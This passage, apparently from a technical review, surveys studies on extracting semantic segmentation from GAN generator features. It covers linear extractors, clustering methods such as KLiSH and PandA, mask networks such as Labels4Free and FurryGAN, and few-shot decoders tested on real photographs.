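The same segmenter produces both the training and test labels, so reproducing the segmenter's mistakes also raises the extractor's score. Xu and Zheng considered it too expensive to label thousands of generated images by hand. Testing on labelled photographs would have required GAN inversion, which they regarded as a separate, difficult problem. Later studies compared linear and nonlinear decoders on hand-labelled faces.

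Xu, Zhang and Hu (2022), in *Extracting Semantic Knowledge from GANs with Unsupervised Learning*, retrained the extractor for faces with DeepLabV3 as the segmenter instead of the UNet. The extractor scored 82.7% on StyleGAN2, 73.8% on StyleGAN and 69.3% on ProgressiveGAN, so the earlier result did not depend on the UNet. This is only a partial check, because both segmenters were trained on CelebAMask-HQ and could share any errors in its human labels.

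To save memory, Xu and colleagues also used only the last layer at each resolution from 64 × 64 up, which reduces the features for StyleGAN2 faces from 5,568 channels to 992. The coarser maps are evidently not necessary for a good segmentation of faces, though they can still influence the layout because the generator computes the finer maps from them. On StyleGAN2 bedrooms, the smaller extractor scored 45.2%, well below the original's 53.9%. The missing layers may be the reason, but the training also differed.

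### How compact the classes are

If each class has its own cone, the feature vectors of a class might also gather around a common centre. To test this, Xu and Zheng generated 3,000 face images with StyleGAN, scaled every pixel's feature vector to length 1, and averaged the vectors of each class to get its centre. They then gave each pixel in other images the class of the nearest centre, using no trained weights. The published examples show recognisable faces with inaccurate boundaries. Xu and Zheng took this as support for the idea that each class has its own cone.

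They gave no score for this test, but Xu and colleagues later reported scores for a similar one. Assigning each pixel to the class with the nearest average feature vector gave an mIoU of 49.6% on StyleGAN2 faces, compared with 82.7% for the trained linear extractor. The scores were 46.6% and 73.8% on StyleGAN faces, and 41.8% and 69.3% on ProgressiveGAN faces. A flat boundary can separate two classes well even if each has a long or irregular shape, but distance from the centre of such a shape is a poor test of whether a pixel belongs to the class. The features are therefore closer to linearly separable than to compactly clustered. Xu and colleagues designed a clustering method around this difference.

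In the same study, Xu and colleagues tested a stricter kind of linear separation by training a support vector machine for each class. This linear classifier has to separate its class from everything else with a single flat boundary, whereas the ordinary extractor only has to score the correct class higher than the others. On StyleGAN2 faces, mIoU fell only from 82.7% with the ordinary extractor to 81.7% with the support vector machines. The relative loss was about 5% or less for six of the nine generators, but it was larger for three scene generators, at 9.8% for StyleGAN churches, 10.9% for ProgressiveGAN bedrooms and 17.2% for StyleGAN bedrooms.

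Xu and Zheng also measured the cosine similarity between feature vectors, which is 1 if two vectors point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. For each class they drew 200 pixels from each of 20 images, then averaged the similarity over all pairs within the class and between it and every other class. Xu reports that on StyleGAN2 faces, eye pixels have an average similarity of 0.81 with each other and at most 0.46 with any other class. Skin pixels average 0.66 with each other and 0.24 with nose pixels, although there is often no visible edge between the two. The gap is much smaller for the upper lip, whose pixels average 0.78 with each other and 0.64 with the mouth interior.

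Hats are the only exception. Two hat pixels have an average similarity of 0.31, lower than the 0.35 between hat and background. On StyleGAN faces, hat pixels are again more similar to hair (0.20) than to each other (0.16), which suggests that the low hat scores are not only due to the averaging. However, the estimate uses 20 images per class, so the sample of hats is small.

### The contribution of each layer

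To see what each layer contributes, Xu and Zheng changed the training so that the scores from each single layer also had to match the segmenter's mask. They gave each of these extra losses a tenth of the weight of the main one. The layout became more refined from the first layer to the last, and the layers near the middle often contained the most information about the classes. Bau and colleagues likewise found the widest variety of matching channels in the middle layers. Xu and Zheng show this result only in pictures and give no score for each layer. They also trained all the layers together, because training each one alone would have taken too much computation, so a layer's mask may be worse than the best mask that layer could produce.

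### Training on 1 to 16 images

Xu and Zheng then reduced the number of labelled images, still using labels from the segmenter instead of a person. They trained five extractors for each setting, each on different images. The table gives the average mIoU for StyleGAN2 and, in brackets, that average as a percentage of the fully trained extractor's score.

| Labelled images | Faces | Bedrooms | Churches |
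|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.6 (69.8%) | 21.5 (39.8%) | 19.7 (52.2%) |
| 4 | 64.8 (81.4%) | 36.5 (67.8%) | 24.2 (64.3%) |
| 8 | 68.4 (85.8%) | 38.6 (71.6%) | 26.3 (69.7%) |
| 16 | 70.2 (88.1%) | 42.2 (78.3%) | 27.7 (73.5%) |
| 51,200 | 79.7 | 53.9 | 37.7 |

With one labelled face, the extractor reaches an average mIoU of 55.6% over five runs, although one run was 5.2 points away from that average. The mIoU with one labelled bedroom is much lower, partly because a single bedroom rarely contains all 16 classes. The extractor gets no example of a class, such as fan, that is missing from the labelled image. Xu points out that users can keep generating images until a rare object appears and label only the images that contain it.

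He gives two reasons why so few images are enough: training is a convex problem, and a linear rule should not overfit much if the generator encodes the classes linearly. It also helps that one image provides many pixels, up to about a million for a face, though neighbouring pixels are nearly duplicates. For StyleGAN and StyleGAN2, Xu and Zheng also drew new random noise for the generator's layers at every training step, so the small details and the features varied while the mask stayed the same. The success with 16 faces suggests that the class boundaries are much the same across faces.

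### Editing an image through its mask

Xu and Zheng used extractors trained on eight images to edit generated pictures. The extractor first produces the mask of an image with latent code z₀. The user redraws part of the mask, for example to make the hair longer, and the program then searches for a latent code z whose image has the new mask Y. It minimises

L(P(G(z)), Y) + L_p + 0.001‖z − z₀‖² + 0.001‖z‖²

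P(G(z)) stands for the extractor's scores for the new image, and L is the same cross-entropy loss as before. L_p measures how much the colours change outside the edited area. The last two terms keep the new code near the old one and within the range of ordinary codes. The search takes 50 gradient steps. (The supplement prints a colour loss in place of the first term, apparently because it swaps the formulas for two editing methods.)

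Users can also edit a picture by painting colours onto it, but the program may then make the wrong change. When users painted over hair to remove it, colour-based editing tended only to lighten it, while editing through the mask more often changed its shape. In Xu's examples, the extractor trained on eight images succeeds in most edits, but the same procedure usually fails with the UNet in its place. Xu and Zheng suspect that the optimisation is harder when the gradient has to pass through the whole UNet. Adding hats and eyeglasses sometimes lowered the quality of the picture, which they attribute to the rarity of these items in the training photographs.

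The same idea can generate an image from a layout alone. The program draws 10 random latent codes for a face, or 100 for a bedroom or church, keeps the one whose mask is closest to the target, and improves it over 50 steps. For 100 target masks and 10 images per mask, Xu and Zheng measured the mIoU between the target and the segmenter's mask of the result:

| Source of the mask during the search | Faces | Bedrooms | Churches |
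|---|---|---|---|
| Extractor, 1 image | 37.2 | 17.5 | 16.0 |
| Extractor, 8 images | 39.4 | 21.7 | 19.6 |
| Extractor, 16 images | 40.0 | 22.3 | 20.4 |
| Pretrained segmenter | 34.3 | 17.3 | 23.1 |

The extractor scores higher than the pretrained segmenter on faces and bedrooms, even though the segmenter should have an advantage because it also does the scoring. All the scores are low, and the images match the layouts only roughly. On faces, going from 1 to 16 labelled images raises these scores by less than 3 points, but raises segmentation accuracy by nearly 15. The search for a latent code, or the range of images the generator can make, therefore seems to limit the result more than the extractor does.

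These edits show that the extractor's scores still track the image when the latent code changes, but not that the generator uses the class directions in T to draw the image, because a new latent code changes all the features together. A direct test would shift the features of chosen pixels along one of these directions and leave the rest unchanged, much as Bau and colleagues did with sets of channels.

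### The missing test on an untrained generator

A probe with 5,568 inputs might find useful patterns even in a network with random weights. Researchers often check for this by fitting the same probe to an untrained copy of the network. Xu and Zheng report no such test, and no published study appears to have applied this probe to an untrained GAN generator.

The closest evidence comes from Stable Diffusion, which is not a GAN and generates images by removing noise step by step. Chen, Viégas and Wattenberg (2023), in *Beyond Surface Statistics*, trained linear probes on its layers to separate the main object from the background. They scored the masks with the Dice coefficient, twice the area two masks share divided by the sum of their areas. The probes averaged 0.85 on the trained network and reached at most 0.30 on a randomised one. For a single mask, these values correspond to IoUs of 0.74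 and 0.18. Du, Kolkin and colleagues (2023), in *Generative Models*, added small trainable adapters to several generators to make them output properties such as depth and surface orientation. The adapters failed to recover surface orientation from a randomly initialised Stable Diffusion network, but Du and colleagues did not repeat that control with StyleGAN.

*StyleGAN knows Normal, Depth, Albedo, and More* (2023) includes a control indicating that StyleGAN is not a "generic image regressor" that could be made to output any map. The control covers only what a trained StyleGAN can produce, so it does not measure how much an untrained one would reveal.

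The test is hard to set up for a GAN because an untrained generator's images contain no beds or noses to label. *Learning to See by Looking at Noise* (2021) used images from untrained StyleGAN2 networks and noted that those made with the default starting weights lack fine detail. One solution would be to give a trained and an untrained generator the same latent code, then use the mask of the trained generator's image as the label for the untrained generator's features.

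The score might be well above zero, because on aligned faces a probe could label much of the skin, hair and background from a pixel's position alone. *A Random CNN Sees Objects* (2021) also found that randomly initialised convolutional networks can locate objects in photographs, possibly because plain backgrounds tend to produce zeros in the deeper layers. A generator doesn't take a photograph as input, so this result doesn't carry over directly.

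Position probably doesn't explain all of the extractor's accuracy. Beds vary in position, size and angle between bedrooms, and the extractor still scores 90.9% for them. Position could contribute a lot for faces, and a probe given only each pixel's coordinates would be an easy way to measure how much.

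## Finding segments without labels by clustering features

A linear probe is trained on pixels labeled as bed or wall to find the boundary between feature vectors that best reproduces those labels. Clustering groups feature vectors that lie close together, without using labels. If the groups match beds and walls, the differences between these classes must be among the largest differences in the features.

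Good results with a probe do not guarantee that clustering will find the same segments. Suppose nose and cheek pixels differ by exactly 2 in one of 512 channels, while the other 511 vary at random with a variance of 1. A linear probe can separate the two classes perfectly using that one channel. But the average squared distance is 1,022 between two nose pixels and 1,026 between a nose pixel and a cheek pixel, so a method based on distance can barely separate the classes.

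### K-means on one layer

The most common clustering method is k-means. It starts with K centres, assigns each vector to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its vectors, and repeats until the assignments settle. In *Editing in Style*, Collins, Bala and colleagues (2020) used spherical k-means, which compares vectors by angle and ignores their length. They generated 200 images, recorded the features of one layer, and scaled each channel to zero mean and unit variance. A layer with a 32 × 32 grid gives 204,800 vectors from 200 images. The method pools all the vectors without recording which image each came from or its position in that image.

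In a StyleGAN face generator, the clusters matched parts such as the eyes, nose and mouth. In a bedroom generator, they matched beds, pillows and windows. Because of the pooling, one cluster can mark the same part in every image.

Collins and colleagues chose both the layer and K by eye. They tried several combinations and kept the one whose maps divided the images most clearly into objects. For both faces and bedrooms, the chosen layer was the first with a 32 × 32 grid. They then named the clusters, which requires looking at five to ten images, and merged any that covered the same part. The whole process takes only minutes, but the result was selected by people who already knew what eyes and pillows look like. There is also no IoU to show how accurate the clusters are.

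Other studies that compared layers reached similar conclusions. Zindancıoğlu and Sezgin (2021), in *Perceptually Validated Precise Local Editing for Facial Action Units with StyleGAN*, also chose a 32 × 32 layer, partly by visual inspection. *Segmentation in Style* reports that clusters from later layers are finer but less meaningful than those from earlier layers.

Collins and colleagues also tested the clusters less subjectively, by using them to edit images. For each channel, they calculated how much of its total squared value fell inside a given cluster, such as the eyes. They then took the styles of the channels most concentrated there from one face and applied them to another. A style acts at every position, so the procedure doesn't confine the change to the eyes. But across 50,000 faces, edits to the eyes and mouth stayed mostly within those regions, while edits to the nose also slightly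 changed the rest of the face. The channels that the clustering links to a region therefore largely control how that region looks.

### Parts and appearances

Oldfield, Tzelepis and colleagues (2022), in *PandA*, separated where something is from what it looks like. They wrote the feature map of image i as a table Zᵢ, with one row per channel and one column per position, and approximated it as

Zᵢ ≈ A Λᵢ Pᵀ

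Each column of P is a "part", a pattern over positions that might be high where the eyes usually are. Each column of A is an "appearance", a direction in the space of feature vectors. Λᵢ gives the amount of each appearance in each part of image i. A and P are the same for all images, and the method finds them by minimising

Σᵢ ‖Zᵢ − A(AᵀZᵢP)Pᵀ‖², with no negative numbers in P

It repeatedly takes a gradient step on P, sets any negative values to zero, and then takes a step on A. Keeping the values non-negative makes the parts settle on separate regions. When negative values are allowed, parts can cancel each other out, and Oldfield and colleagues found that they then spread over the whole image. Training takes less than a minute.

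The parts are templates shared by a set of images, so they work best on aligned faces. For animals or cars, whose position varies, an optional step adapts the templates to a single image in about an eighth of a second.

The appearances are closer to a segmentation based on features alone. Multiplying a position's feature vector by one column of A gives a score, and keeping the positions that score above average gives a mask. This is a linear classifier whose direction comes from the structure of the features instead of labels. Oldfield and colleagues tried the method on ProgressiveGAN, three versions of StyleGAN, and BigGAN, a generator that covers many object categories. In all five, the method frequently found an appearance that corresponded to the background. Adding this appearance to the features at an object's position replaced the object with a suitable background.

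The method starts its search for A from the directions in which the features vary most. It still works from a random start, but the most common concepts no longer come first. So the background seems to be one of the main sources of variation in the features, as clustering requires.

Oldfield and colleagues compared PandA's background masks with those of a pretrained segmenter on 1,000 StyleGAN2 images from each of four categories. The average IoU was 0.65 for dogs, 0.54 for cats, 0.52 for faces from artworks and 0.46 for photographic faces. A rival method that derives masks from changes to the latent code scored 0.48, 0.34, 0.28 and 0.37, in the same order. PandA's masks find the background only roughly, which is unsurprising because they use one direction and one threshold.

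### Merging clusters that a linear classifier confuses

K-means works best when each class gathers around a centre, and Xu and colleagues had found that the classes in GAN features do not. On faces, k-means tends to cut the hair into several pieces and miss small parts such as eyebrows and lips. Their own algorithm, KLiSH (K-means with Linear Separability Heuristic), starts from many small pieces and merges them:

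1. Run k-means with a large number of clusters, such as 100, so that most of them lie within a single class.
2. For each cluster, train a support vector machine (SVM) to separate it from everything else. Calculate the IoU between the vectors the SVM accepts and the vectors in the cluster. Discard clusters with an unusually low IoU, which often straddle several classes, and run k-means again from the remaining centres.
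3. Train new SVMs and find the cluster p with the lowest IoU.
4. Find the cluster q that is most easily confused with p, and merge the two.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until only one cluster is left, then pick the stage with the most useful set of clusters.

To measure confusion, KLiSH turns each SVM's score s for a vector into a confidence, (s + 1)/2, clipped to the range 0 to 1. It then calculates the cosine similarity between two clusters' confidences over all vectors. Suppose the confidences for four pixels are (0.6, 0.4, 0.1, 0) for cluster p, (0.8, 0.9, 0, 0) for a hair cluster and (0, 0.1, 0.9, 1) for a skin cluster. The similarity is 0.96 between p and hair but only 0.13 between p and skin, so KLiSH merges p with the hair cluster.

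The algorithm relies on the assumption that a cluster is more likely to be a real class if a flat boundary separates it well from everything else. It merges clusters without using labels, but the assumption comes from earlier experiments that used them.

Xu and colleagues ran KLiSH on 256 images from each face generator and tested it on 10,000 others. To score the clusters, they assigned each to one of the pretrained segmenter's 15 classes, or to none, choosing the assignments that gave the highest mIoU. Several clusters could share a class. The table gives the mIoU in percent for the best of five runs, with the number of clusters they chose for later use. Hierarchical clustering repeatedly merges the closest groups, and the table shows the better of two versions. The last column is for the linear extractor trained with labels.

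| Face generator | Clusters | K-means | Hierarchical | KLiSH | With labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StyleGAN2 | 26 | 52.6 | 46.9 | 56.3 | 82.7 |
| StyleGAN | 30 | 38.5 | 31.7 | 45.7 | 73.8 |
| ProgressiveGAN | 26 | 17.4 | 19.2 | 29.0 | 69.3 |

KLiSH is the best clustering method on every generator, though its lead over k-means on StyleGAN2 is small. With 20 clusters, it also leads on StyleGAN2, by 52.7% to 50.2%. Hierarchical clustering was at a disadvantage because its memory needs limited it to 16 images at low resolution. On two generators, the published k-means scores for 26 clusters are identical to those for 30, which may be a copying error.

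The gap between KLiSH and the labelled extractor is much larger, at 26 points for StyleGAN2 and 40 for ProgressiveGAN. ProgressiveGAN scores only 4.5 points below StyleGAN with labels, but 17 points below without them. Its features do contain boundaries between the classes, but evidently other boundaries stand out more.

The mIoU can also be high for methods that split a class into pieces, because the scoring step merges the pieces. The adjusted Rand index penalises such splits. It measures how often two segmentations agree on whether a pair of pixels belongs together, corrected for chance. On StyleGAN2, KLiSH scores 65.4 and k-means 25.1, where 100 is perfect. One version of hierarchical clustering scores 69.2, although it failed to find the eyes, nose or lips. Large regions account for most pairs of pixels, so missing a small part lowers the score only slightly.

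To test KLiSH on real photographs, Xu and colleagues generated 50,000 faces with masks from its clusters and trained an ordinary segmentation network on them. On the test photographs in CelebAMask-HQ, the network reached an mIoU of 47.2%, compared with 36.6% when the masks came from hierarchical clustering. Masks from a linear extractor trained on one labelled face gave 47.1%. The researchers used 100 labelled photographs to match the clusters to classes, but not to train the network.

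KLiSH's advantage came largely from the nose (76.0% against 19.3%) and the neck (70.1% against 34.6%). Hierarchical clustering did better on eyes (62.6% against 50.4%). KLiSH scored zero on hats and earrings, which the labelled extractor also segmented poorly. The network also had trouble with a hand in front of a face, which is rare in the training data.

### Clusters early in training

All of these clusters come from fully trained generators. Lee, Kim and colleagues also looked at generators early in training in *Generator Knows What Discriminator Should Learn in Unconditional GANs* (2022). They applied k-means with six clusters to 32 × 32 feature maps and found that the clusters already showed the rough shape and location of objects, as did the images. They show this only with pictures, so it is unclear how accurate the clusters were or exactly when they formed. Bau and colleagues' count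 of matching channels kept rising during training, which suggests that much of the detail comes later.

Lee and colleagues then used the features to help train the discriminator. They added a small decoder to it that predicts the generator's 64 × 64 feature map from the generated image alone. The extra loss is the cosine distance between the predicted and actual feature vectors. The decoder predicts the raw features, and the clusters were used only for visualisation. The loss does not update the generator, because the generator could reduce the loss by making its features trivial to predict.

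The images improved on most datasets. For StyleGAN2, the FID (lower is better) fell from 3.71 to 3.14 on faces, from 7.98 to 5.28 on cats and from 3.97 to 3.15 on churches. The gain was mainly in variety. On cats, recall, which measures how much of the range of real images the generator covers, rose from 0.27 to 0.38. Precision, which measures realism, fell slightly from 0.60 to 0.58.

In training on cats, predicting the features could make the images worse at the very start. After several thousand steps, the generator began to improve faster than without the extra loss, so the features were useful by roughly that point. With only 2,000 training faces and a method that prevents overfitting, the extra loss worsened the FID from 16.49 to 18.28. Lee and colleagues suspect that this is too few images for the generator to learn meaningful features.

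The discriminator may benefit because the features encode objects and parts. In a preliminary experiment, Lee and colleagues had it predict hand-drawn masks of real scenes, and this also lowered the FID. But any detailed target that varies across the image might help to some extent. Using features from an untrained generator as the target would be a good test of this.

### Masks learned by pasting objects onto new backgrounds

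Another way to avoid labels is to look for the part of an image that one can cut out and paste onto another background. This gives only two segments, but it can use the discriminator's realism score in place of labels.

Abdal, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *Labels4Free*, added a small mask network to a StyleGAN2 generator with frozen weights. The network takes features from several layers and gives each pixel a value M between 0 and 1. The composite image is

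M · G(z) + (1 − M) · G_bg(z′)

where G(z) is an ordinary generated image and G_bg(z′) is a background. To make backgrounds, Abdal and colleagues used a second copy of the generator and set the channels of its first layer to zero, which removes the object. The discriminator tries to distinguish the composites from real photographs. If the mask cuts off half a face, the composite looks wrong, and the gradient pushes the mask network to include the missing half. Training changes only the mask network and the discriminator.

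A mask of all ones is a trivial solution, because it returns the original image, which already looks real. Abdal and colleagues countered this in several ways, including penalties for leaving too little of the image to the background. When Bae, Kwon and Uh (2022) retrained Labels4Free on cat faces in *FurryGAN*, every mask covered the whole image until they set a minimum area for the background. Researchers therefore partly choose the size of the foreground.

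On 1,000 generated faces, the Labels4Free masks agreed with a pretrained segmenter at an mIoU of 0.90 with truncation and 0.82 without it. Truncation keeps latent codes close to the average, which produces more typical faces. PSeg, an earlier unsupervised method, scored 0.67 with truncation and 0.66 without. The generator's weights were frozen, so the masks rely on features it had already learned from whole images. However, the mask network is nonlinear, so its success is weaker evidence that those features encode segmentation than a linear probe's would be.

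FurryGAN trains separate generators for the foreground, background and mask together from the start. The discriminator judges the foreground image by itself as well as the composite. Without the separate foreground test, the background generator tended to draw the whole picture, including the object. The mask is the sum of a coarse mask for the overall shape and a fine mask for hair, fur and whiskers. One penalty applies if the coarse mask covers less than 35% of the image. Another keeps the mask from spreading by discouraging the composite from differing too much from the background.

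On generated faces, Bae and colleagues measured an mIoU of 0.88 for FurryGAN and 0.78 for Labels4Free without truncation, and 0.91 and 0.85 with it. FurryGAN's lead depends partly on which segmenter supplies the reference masks. With the segmenter that Abdal and colleagues had used, the scores with truncation were 0.92 and 0.91. On real photographs, which both methods segmented through GAN inversion, they tied at 0.87. People still preferred FurryGAN's masks in about 88% of comparisons on these photographs. The mIoU scores probably don't reflect this preference because fine hair covers too few pixels to affect them much.

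FurryGAN is weaker evidence of emergent segmentation than Labels4Free. FurryGAN's training objective rewards separating the foreground from the background, so we would expect its features to separate them.

### Who names the segments, and how many there are

Clustering does not name the segments it finds. Collins and colleagues named their clusters by hand. In *StyleFusion* (2021), which applies hierarchical clustering to all of StyleGAN's layers together, people also reviewed, named and merged the clusters. This took several minutes for each kind of image. According to *Self-Supervised One-Shot Learning for Automatic Segmentation of StyleGAN Images* (2023), *Segmentation in Style* uses a separate trained encoder to label its clusters.

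The number of segments is also a choice. KLiSH merges its starting clusters until one is left, producing a segmentation at every count along the way, and Xu and colleagues selected 26 clusters for StyleGAN2 faces and 11 for cars. Merging can instead stop once every cluster passes an IoU threshold, but someone has to choose that threshold. With few parts, PandA finds regions as large as the whole face, and with more it finds eyebrows and teeth. Both are reasonable ways to divide a face. Xu and colleagues' scoring merges the left and right eyes, so a method that separates them would lose nothing, but the result would look wrong to someone who wanted a single class for eyes.

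Even with only two segments, people can disagree about where the boundary should be. FurryGAN often includes the road under a car in the foreground, which Bae and colleagues consider reasonable because the two are physically close. To resolve such cases, they suggest marking what belongs to the object with a few scribbles on one or a few images.

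## Training on a handful of labelled images and testing on real photographs

One can outline the wanted segments in a few images and train a small decoder to find them in the features, instead of naming clusters afterwards. Xu and Zheng's tests with few images used labels from a segmenter and generated pictures. Two other studies used hand-drawn outlines and tested the result on real photographs.

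### Twenty outlined images

Galeev, Sofiiuk and colleagues (2020), in *Learning High-Resolution Domain-Specific Representations with a GAN Generator*, trained a decoder that turns StyleGAN's features into a mask, which they call a semantic projection. It works only on generated images, because a photograph has no generator features. They therefore used it to produce training data for an ordinary segmentation network:

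1. Generate 20 images from random latent codes and store the feature maps.
2. Outline the class by hand in each image.
3. Train the decoder to reproduce the outlines from the stored features.
4. Generate many more images and label them with the decoder.
5. Train a segmentation network on these images and masks. Its input is an ordinary image, so it can also segment photographs.

The decoder is small, with 32 channels in each convolution and a sixteenth as many weights as the decoder of DeepLabV3+, a standard segmentation network. Wider layers helped only slightly. On 30 hand-labelled generated faces, it separated hair from background reasonably well after training on a single image, and improved slowly with more than ten. Because the decoder is nonlinear, its accuracy is weaker evidence about the features than a linear probe's would be.

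For the test on photographs, Galeev and colleagues trained one DeepLabV3+ on the decoder's masks and another on 20 hand-labelled photographs. Some of the networks started from random weights and others from weights trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs with object labels. The table gives the IoU on 80 other photographs.

| Class | Starting weights | 20 labelled photographs | 20 labelled generated images |
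|---|---|---|---|
| Hair | ImageNet | 0.819 | 0.876 |
| Car | Random | 0.698 | 0.941 |
| Car | ImageNet | 0.905 | 0.961 |

The generated images helped in every case. For cars, they helped more than pretraining on ImageNet. The network that used them and started from random weights scored 0.941, while the network pretrained on ImageNet and trained on 20 photographs scored 0.905.

Both methods had 20 labelled images, but the face generator had already trained on tens of thousands of unlabelled photographs that the rival network never received. Part of the gain therefore comes from those photographs, which another method might also have used. Galeev and colleagues did compare one of their own methods with rivals that use unlabelled photographs, but only LayerMatch, which trains a network to predict the generator's features. Hair and cars are large, so the experiment does not show whether 20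 images would be enough for smaller things such as eyebrows or number plates.

### One labelled face

Tritrong and colleagues trained a decoder with as few as one labelled image and up to ten classes. Its inputs were StyleGAN2's per-pixel feature vectors, taken from the 4 × 4 to the 512 × 512 layers. To segment photographs, they used GAN inversion, which searches for a latent code that reproduces a given picture. The program generates an image from a trial code, measures how much it differs from the photograph, adjusts the code to reduce the difference, and repeats. Running the generator on the final code gives a feature vector for every pixel, and the decoder assigns each vector to a class. If the generated face matches the photograph closely, its mask also fits the photograph.

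For faces, the labelled examples were photographs from CelebAMask-HQ, so the training features also had to come from inversion. Tritrong and colleagues compared two decoders. The first is a multilayer perceptron (MLP) with two hidden layers, which classifies each pixel from its own vector alone. The second is a convolutional network that also uses a wide area around the pixel. The table gives the decoders' scores on CelebAMask-HQ photographs, in percent.

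| Decoder | Labelled faces | Eyes, mouth and nose | Ten classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | 1 | 71.7 | 77.9 |
| Convolutional | 5 | 82.1 | 83.9 |
| Convolutional | 10 | 83.5 | 85.2 |
| MLP | 1 | 75.3 | 74.1 |
| MLP | 5 | 77.8 | 79.6 |
| MLP | 10 | 77.2 | 77.2 |

These are weighted IoUs, in which each class counts in proportion to its share of the pixels. Skin, hair and background dominate the ten-class score, and eyebrows hardly affect it. With ten labelled images, the convolutional decoder scores 85.2 by this measure but would score 68.2 as an ordinary mean. It scores 90.0 for skin and 84.6 for the mouth, but only 27.0 for ears and 23.6 for clothes. Tritrong and colleagues attribute the low score for clothes to the variety of clothing. Xu and Zheng's linear extractor segmented clothes far better on generated faces, so the features do distinguish clothes from other classes. Either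 ten examples are too few to learn the boundary, or inversion reproduces clothing badly.

The MLP did worse with ten labelled images than with five, and without repeated runs we can't tell how much the scores vary. Differences of two or three points in this table may be due to chance.

To estimate how many labels the features save, Tritrong and colleagues trained a UNet directly on labelled photographs from CelebAMask-HQ. The UNet needed about 150 photographs to match their decoder trained on one labelled image, and about 500 to match it trained on ten. They mention no pretraining for the UNet, and in Galeev and colleagues' car experiment, ImageNet weights alone raised the IoU from 0.698 to 0.905. A pretrained UNet might have needed far fewer than 150 photographs. Still, the decoder learned ten classes from a single labelled face, and features from five other networks trained on faces gave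 lower scores than the GAN's with the same labels.

### A network that needs no inversion

Inversion is slow because each photograph requires many forward and backward passes through the generator. It also works only on pictures like those the generator makes, which for faces means exactly one face, centred and upright. Tritrong and colleagues addressed these problems in much the same way as Galeev and colleagues. They generated 5,000 images, labelled them with the ten-label decoder, and trained a UNet on the pairs. They call this "auto-shot" segmentation.

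They trained the UNet on the decoder's scores for all the classes instead of a single class per pixel, so an uncertain pixel at the edge of the hair stayed uncertain in the training data. This raised the weighted IoU from 82.1 to 84.5 on faces, from 69.9 to 72.3 on horses and from 70.6 to 72.6 on cars. During training, they also flipped the images, rotated them by up to 10 degrees, scaled them by a factor between 0.5 and 2, and shifted them by up to half their size. The resulting network can segment several faces of different sizes in one photograph, although every training image began as a single centred face.

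On CelebAMask-HQ, the UNet scored 84.5, close to the 85.2 scored by the decoder that labelled its training data. The UNet was better on hair (84.0 against 79.2), ears (37.3 against 27.0) and eyebrows (68.2 against 63.1), but worse on clothes (15.5 against 23.6). A network can outperform the source of its labels if the errors in those labels average out over thousands of images. Inversion may also contribute, because the decoder labels a reconstruction of the photograph, while the UNet labels the photograph itself. If the reconstructed face has slightly shorter hair, even a perfect decoder will mislabel the missing strands.

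### Cars and horses

Faces are an easy case because they are aligned. For cars and horses, Tritrong and colleagues drew their own outlines on generated images, then tested the UNet on photographs from PASCAL-Part, a set of everyday photographs with labelled object parts, cropping each one to the object. The table compares their UNet for cars, trained on ten labelled images, with two versions of a fully supervised network. The second version adds a conditional random field (CRF), which adjusts the mask to follow visible edges. The last row is an ordinary mean.

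| Part | Ten labels | Supervised | Supervised with CRF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Body | 75.5 | 73.4 | 75.4 |
| Window | 62.4 | 61.0 | 61.8 |
| Background | 70.7 | 67.4 | 68.7 |
| Wheel | 57.2 | 66.3 | 64.3 |
| Light | 29.3 | 42.2 | 36.1 |
| Number plate | 17.8 | 41.7 | 35.8 |
| Mean | 52.2 | 58.7 | 57.0 |

With ten labels, the method matches the supervised networks on large parts and falls well behind on small ones. A stronger supervised method scored 66.5 with the background excluded, compared with 47.9 for the UNet on the same terms. On generated cars, a decoder trained on one car from one angle could label cars from other angles, but it sometimes failed when the car was unusually large or small, or when the picture was unrealistic. A number plate may be hard to label because it covers few pixels, the generator may draw it poorly, and the decoder's mistakes carry over to the UNet, but these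 causes can't be separated using the published scores.

Horses need more than one labelled image because they bend, stand and jump, and there is often no clear edge between leg and body. With one labelled image, the decoder often labelled the rider as part of the horse. With ten, the UNet scored 70.5 for neck and torso together and 49.6 for legs, above the supervised methods that reported those parts (66.7 for neck and torso, and at most 46.8 for legs). It scored 50.1 for the head, between the supervised scores of 47.2 and 55.0, but only 19.9 for the tail, against a supervised score of 37.2. Its overall score was 53.1, compared with 60.2 for a method trained on more than 300 labelled images with additional marked body points.

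### Linear and deeper decoders

Tritrong and colleagues compared a linear decoder with five larger ones using one labelled face. Each value a convolutional decoder computes depends on a square window of the enlarged feature map, and larger networks have larger windows.

| Decoder | Window | Weighted IoU |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 1 × 1 | 74.0 |
| MLP, one hidden layer | 1 × 1 | 72.2 |
| MLP, two hidden layers | 1 × 1 | 74.1 |
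| Small convolutional | 15 × 15 | 73.4 |
| Medium convolutional | 31 × 31 | 75.2 |
| Large convolutional | 63 × 63 | 77.9 |

The linear decoder scores only 3.9 points below the best network. Xu and Zheng found the same pattern, but this test uses a human label and real photographs. These results also help to explain why their nonlinear extractors scored slightly higher. Two hidden layers at a single pixel added a negligible 0.1 points, while the large convolutional network added almost four. The gain seems to come from using neighbouring positions rather than a nonlinear rule, at least on the large regions that dominate this score.

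The test has limits. One labelled face may not be enough for an MLP to learn a useful nonlinear rule, even if such a rule exists. In the published pictures, the two-layer MLP's segmentation also matches the outline of the hair better than the linear decoder's, but the improvement affects too few pixels to show up in a weighted score.

### Coarse, middle and fine layers

Tritrong and colleagues also trained the large convolutional decoder on only some of the generator's layers, again with one labelled face.

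| Layers | Grids | Weighted IoU |
|---|---|---|
| Coarse | 4 × 4 and 8 × 8 | 59.6 |
| Middle | 16 × 16 and 32 × 32 | 79.1 |
| Fine | 64 × 64 to 512 × 512 | 69.0 |
| Coarse and middle | 4 × 4 to 32 × 32 | 75.2 |
| Middle and fine | 16 × 16 to 512 × 512 | 75.0 |
| All | 4 × 4 to 512 × 512 | 77.9 |

When each group of layers is used alone, the middle layers do best. Vector length does not explain this, since the three groups provide similar numbers of features per pixel (1,536, 2,048 and 1,920). Experiments by Xu and Zheng and by Collins and colleagues also pointed to the middle layers.

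Oddly, adding features to the middle group lowers the score. With a single labelled face, extra features give the decoder more ways to fit that face by accident. But adding either the coarse or the fine layers lowers the score by about four points, while adding both lowers it by only 1.2, which is hard to explain except as variation between runs. The large gaps between the three separate groups are more reliable than the order of the combinations. The fine layers may still help with details such as eyelashes, which a 32 × 32 grid cannot trace even though it can place an eye. Such details barely affect the weighted score.

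### Regions with no meaning

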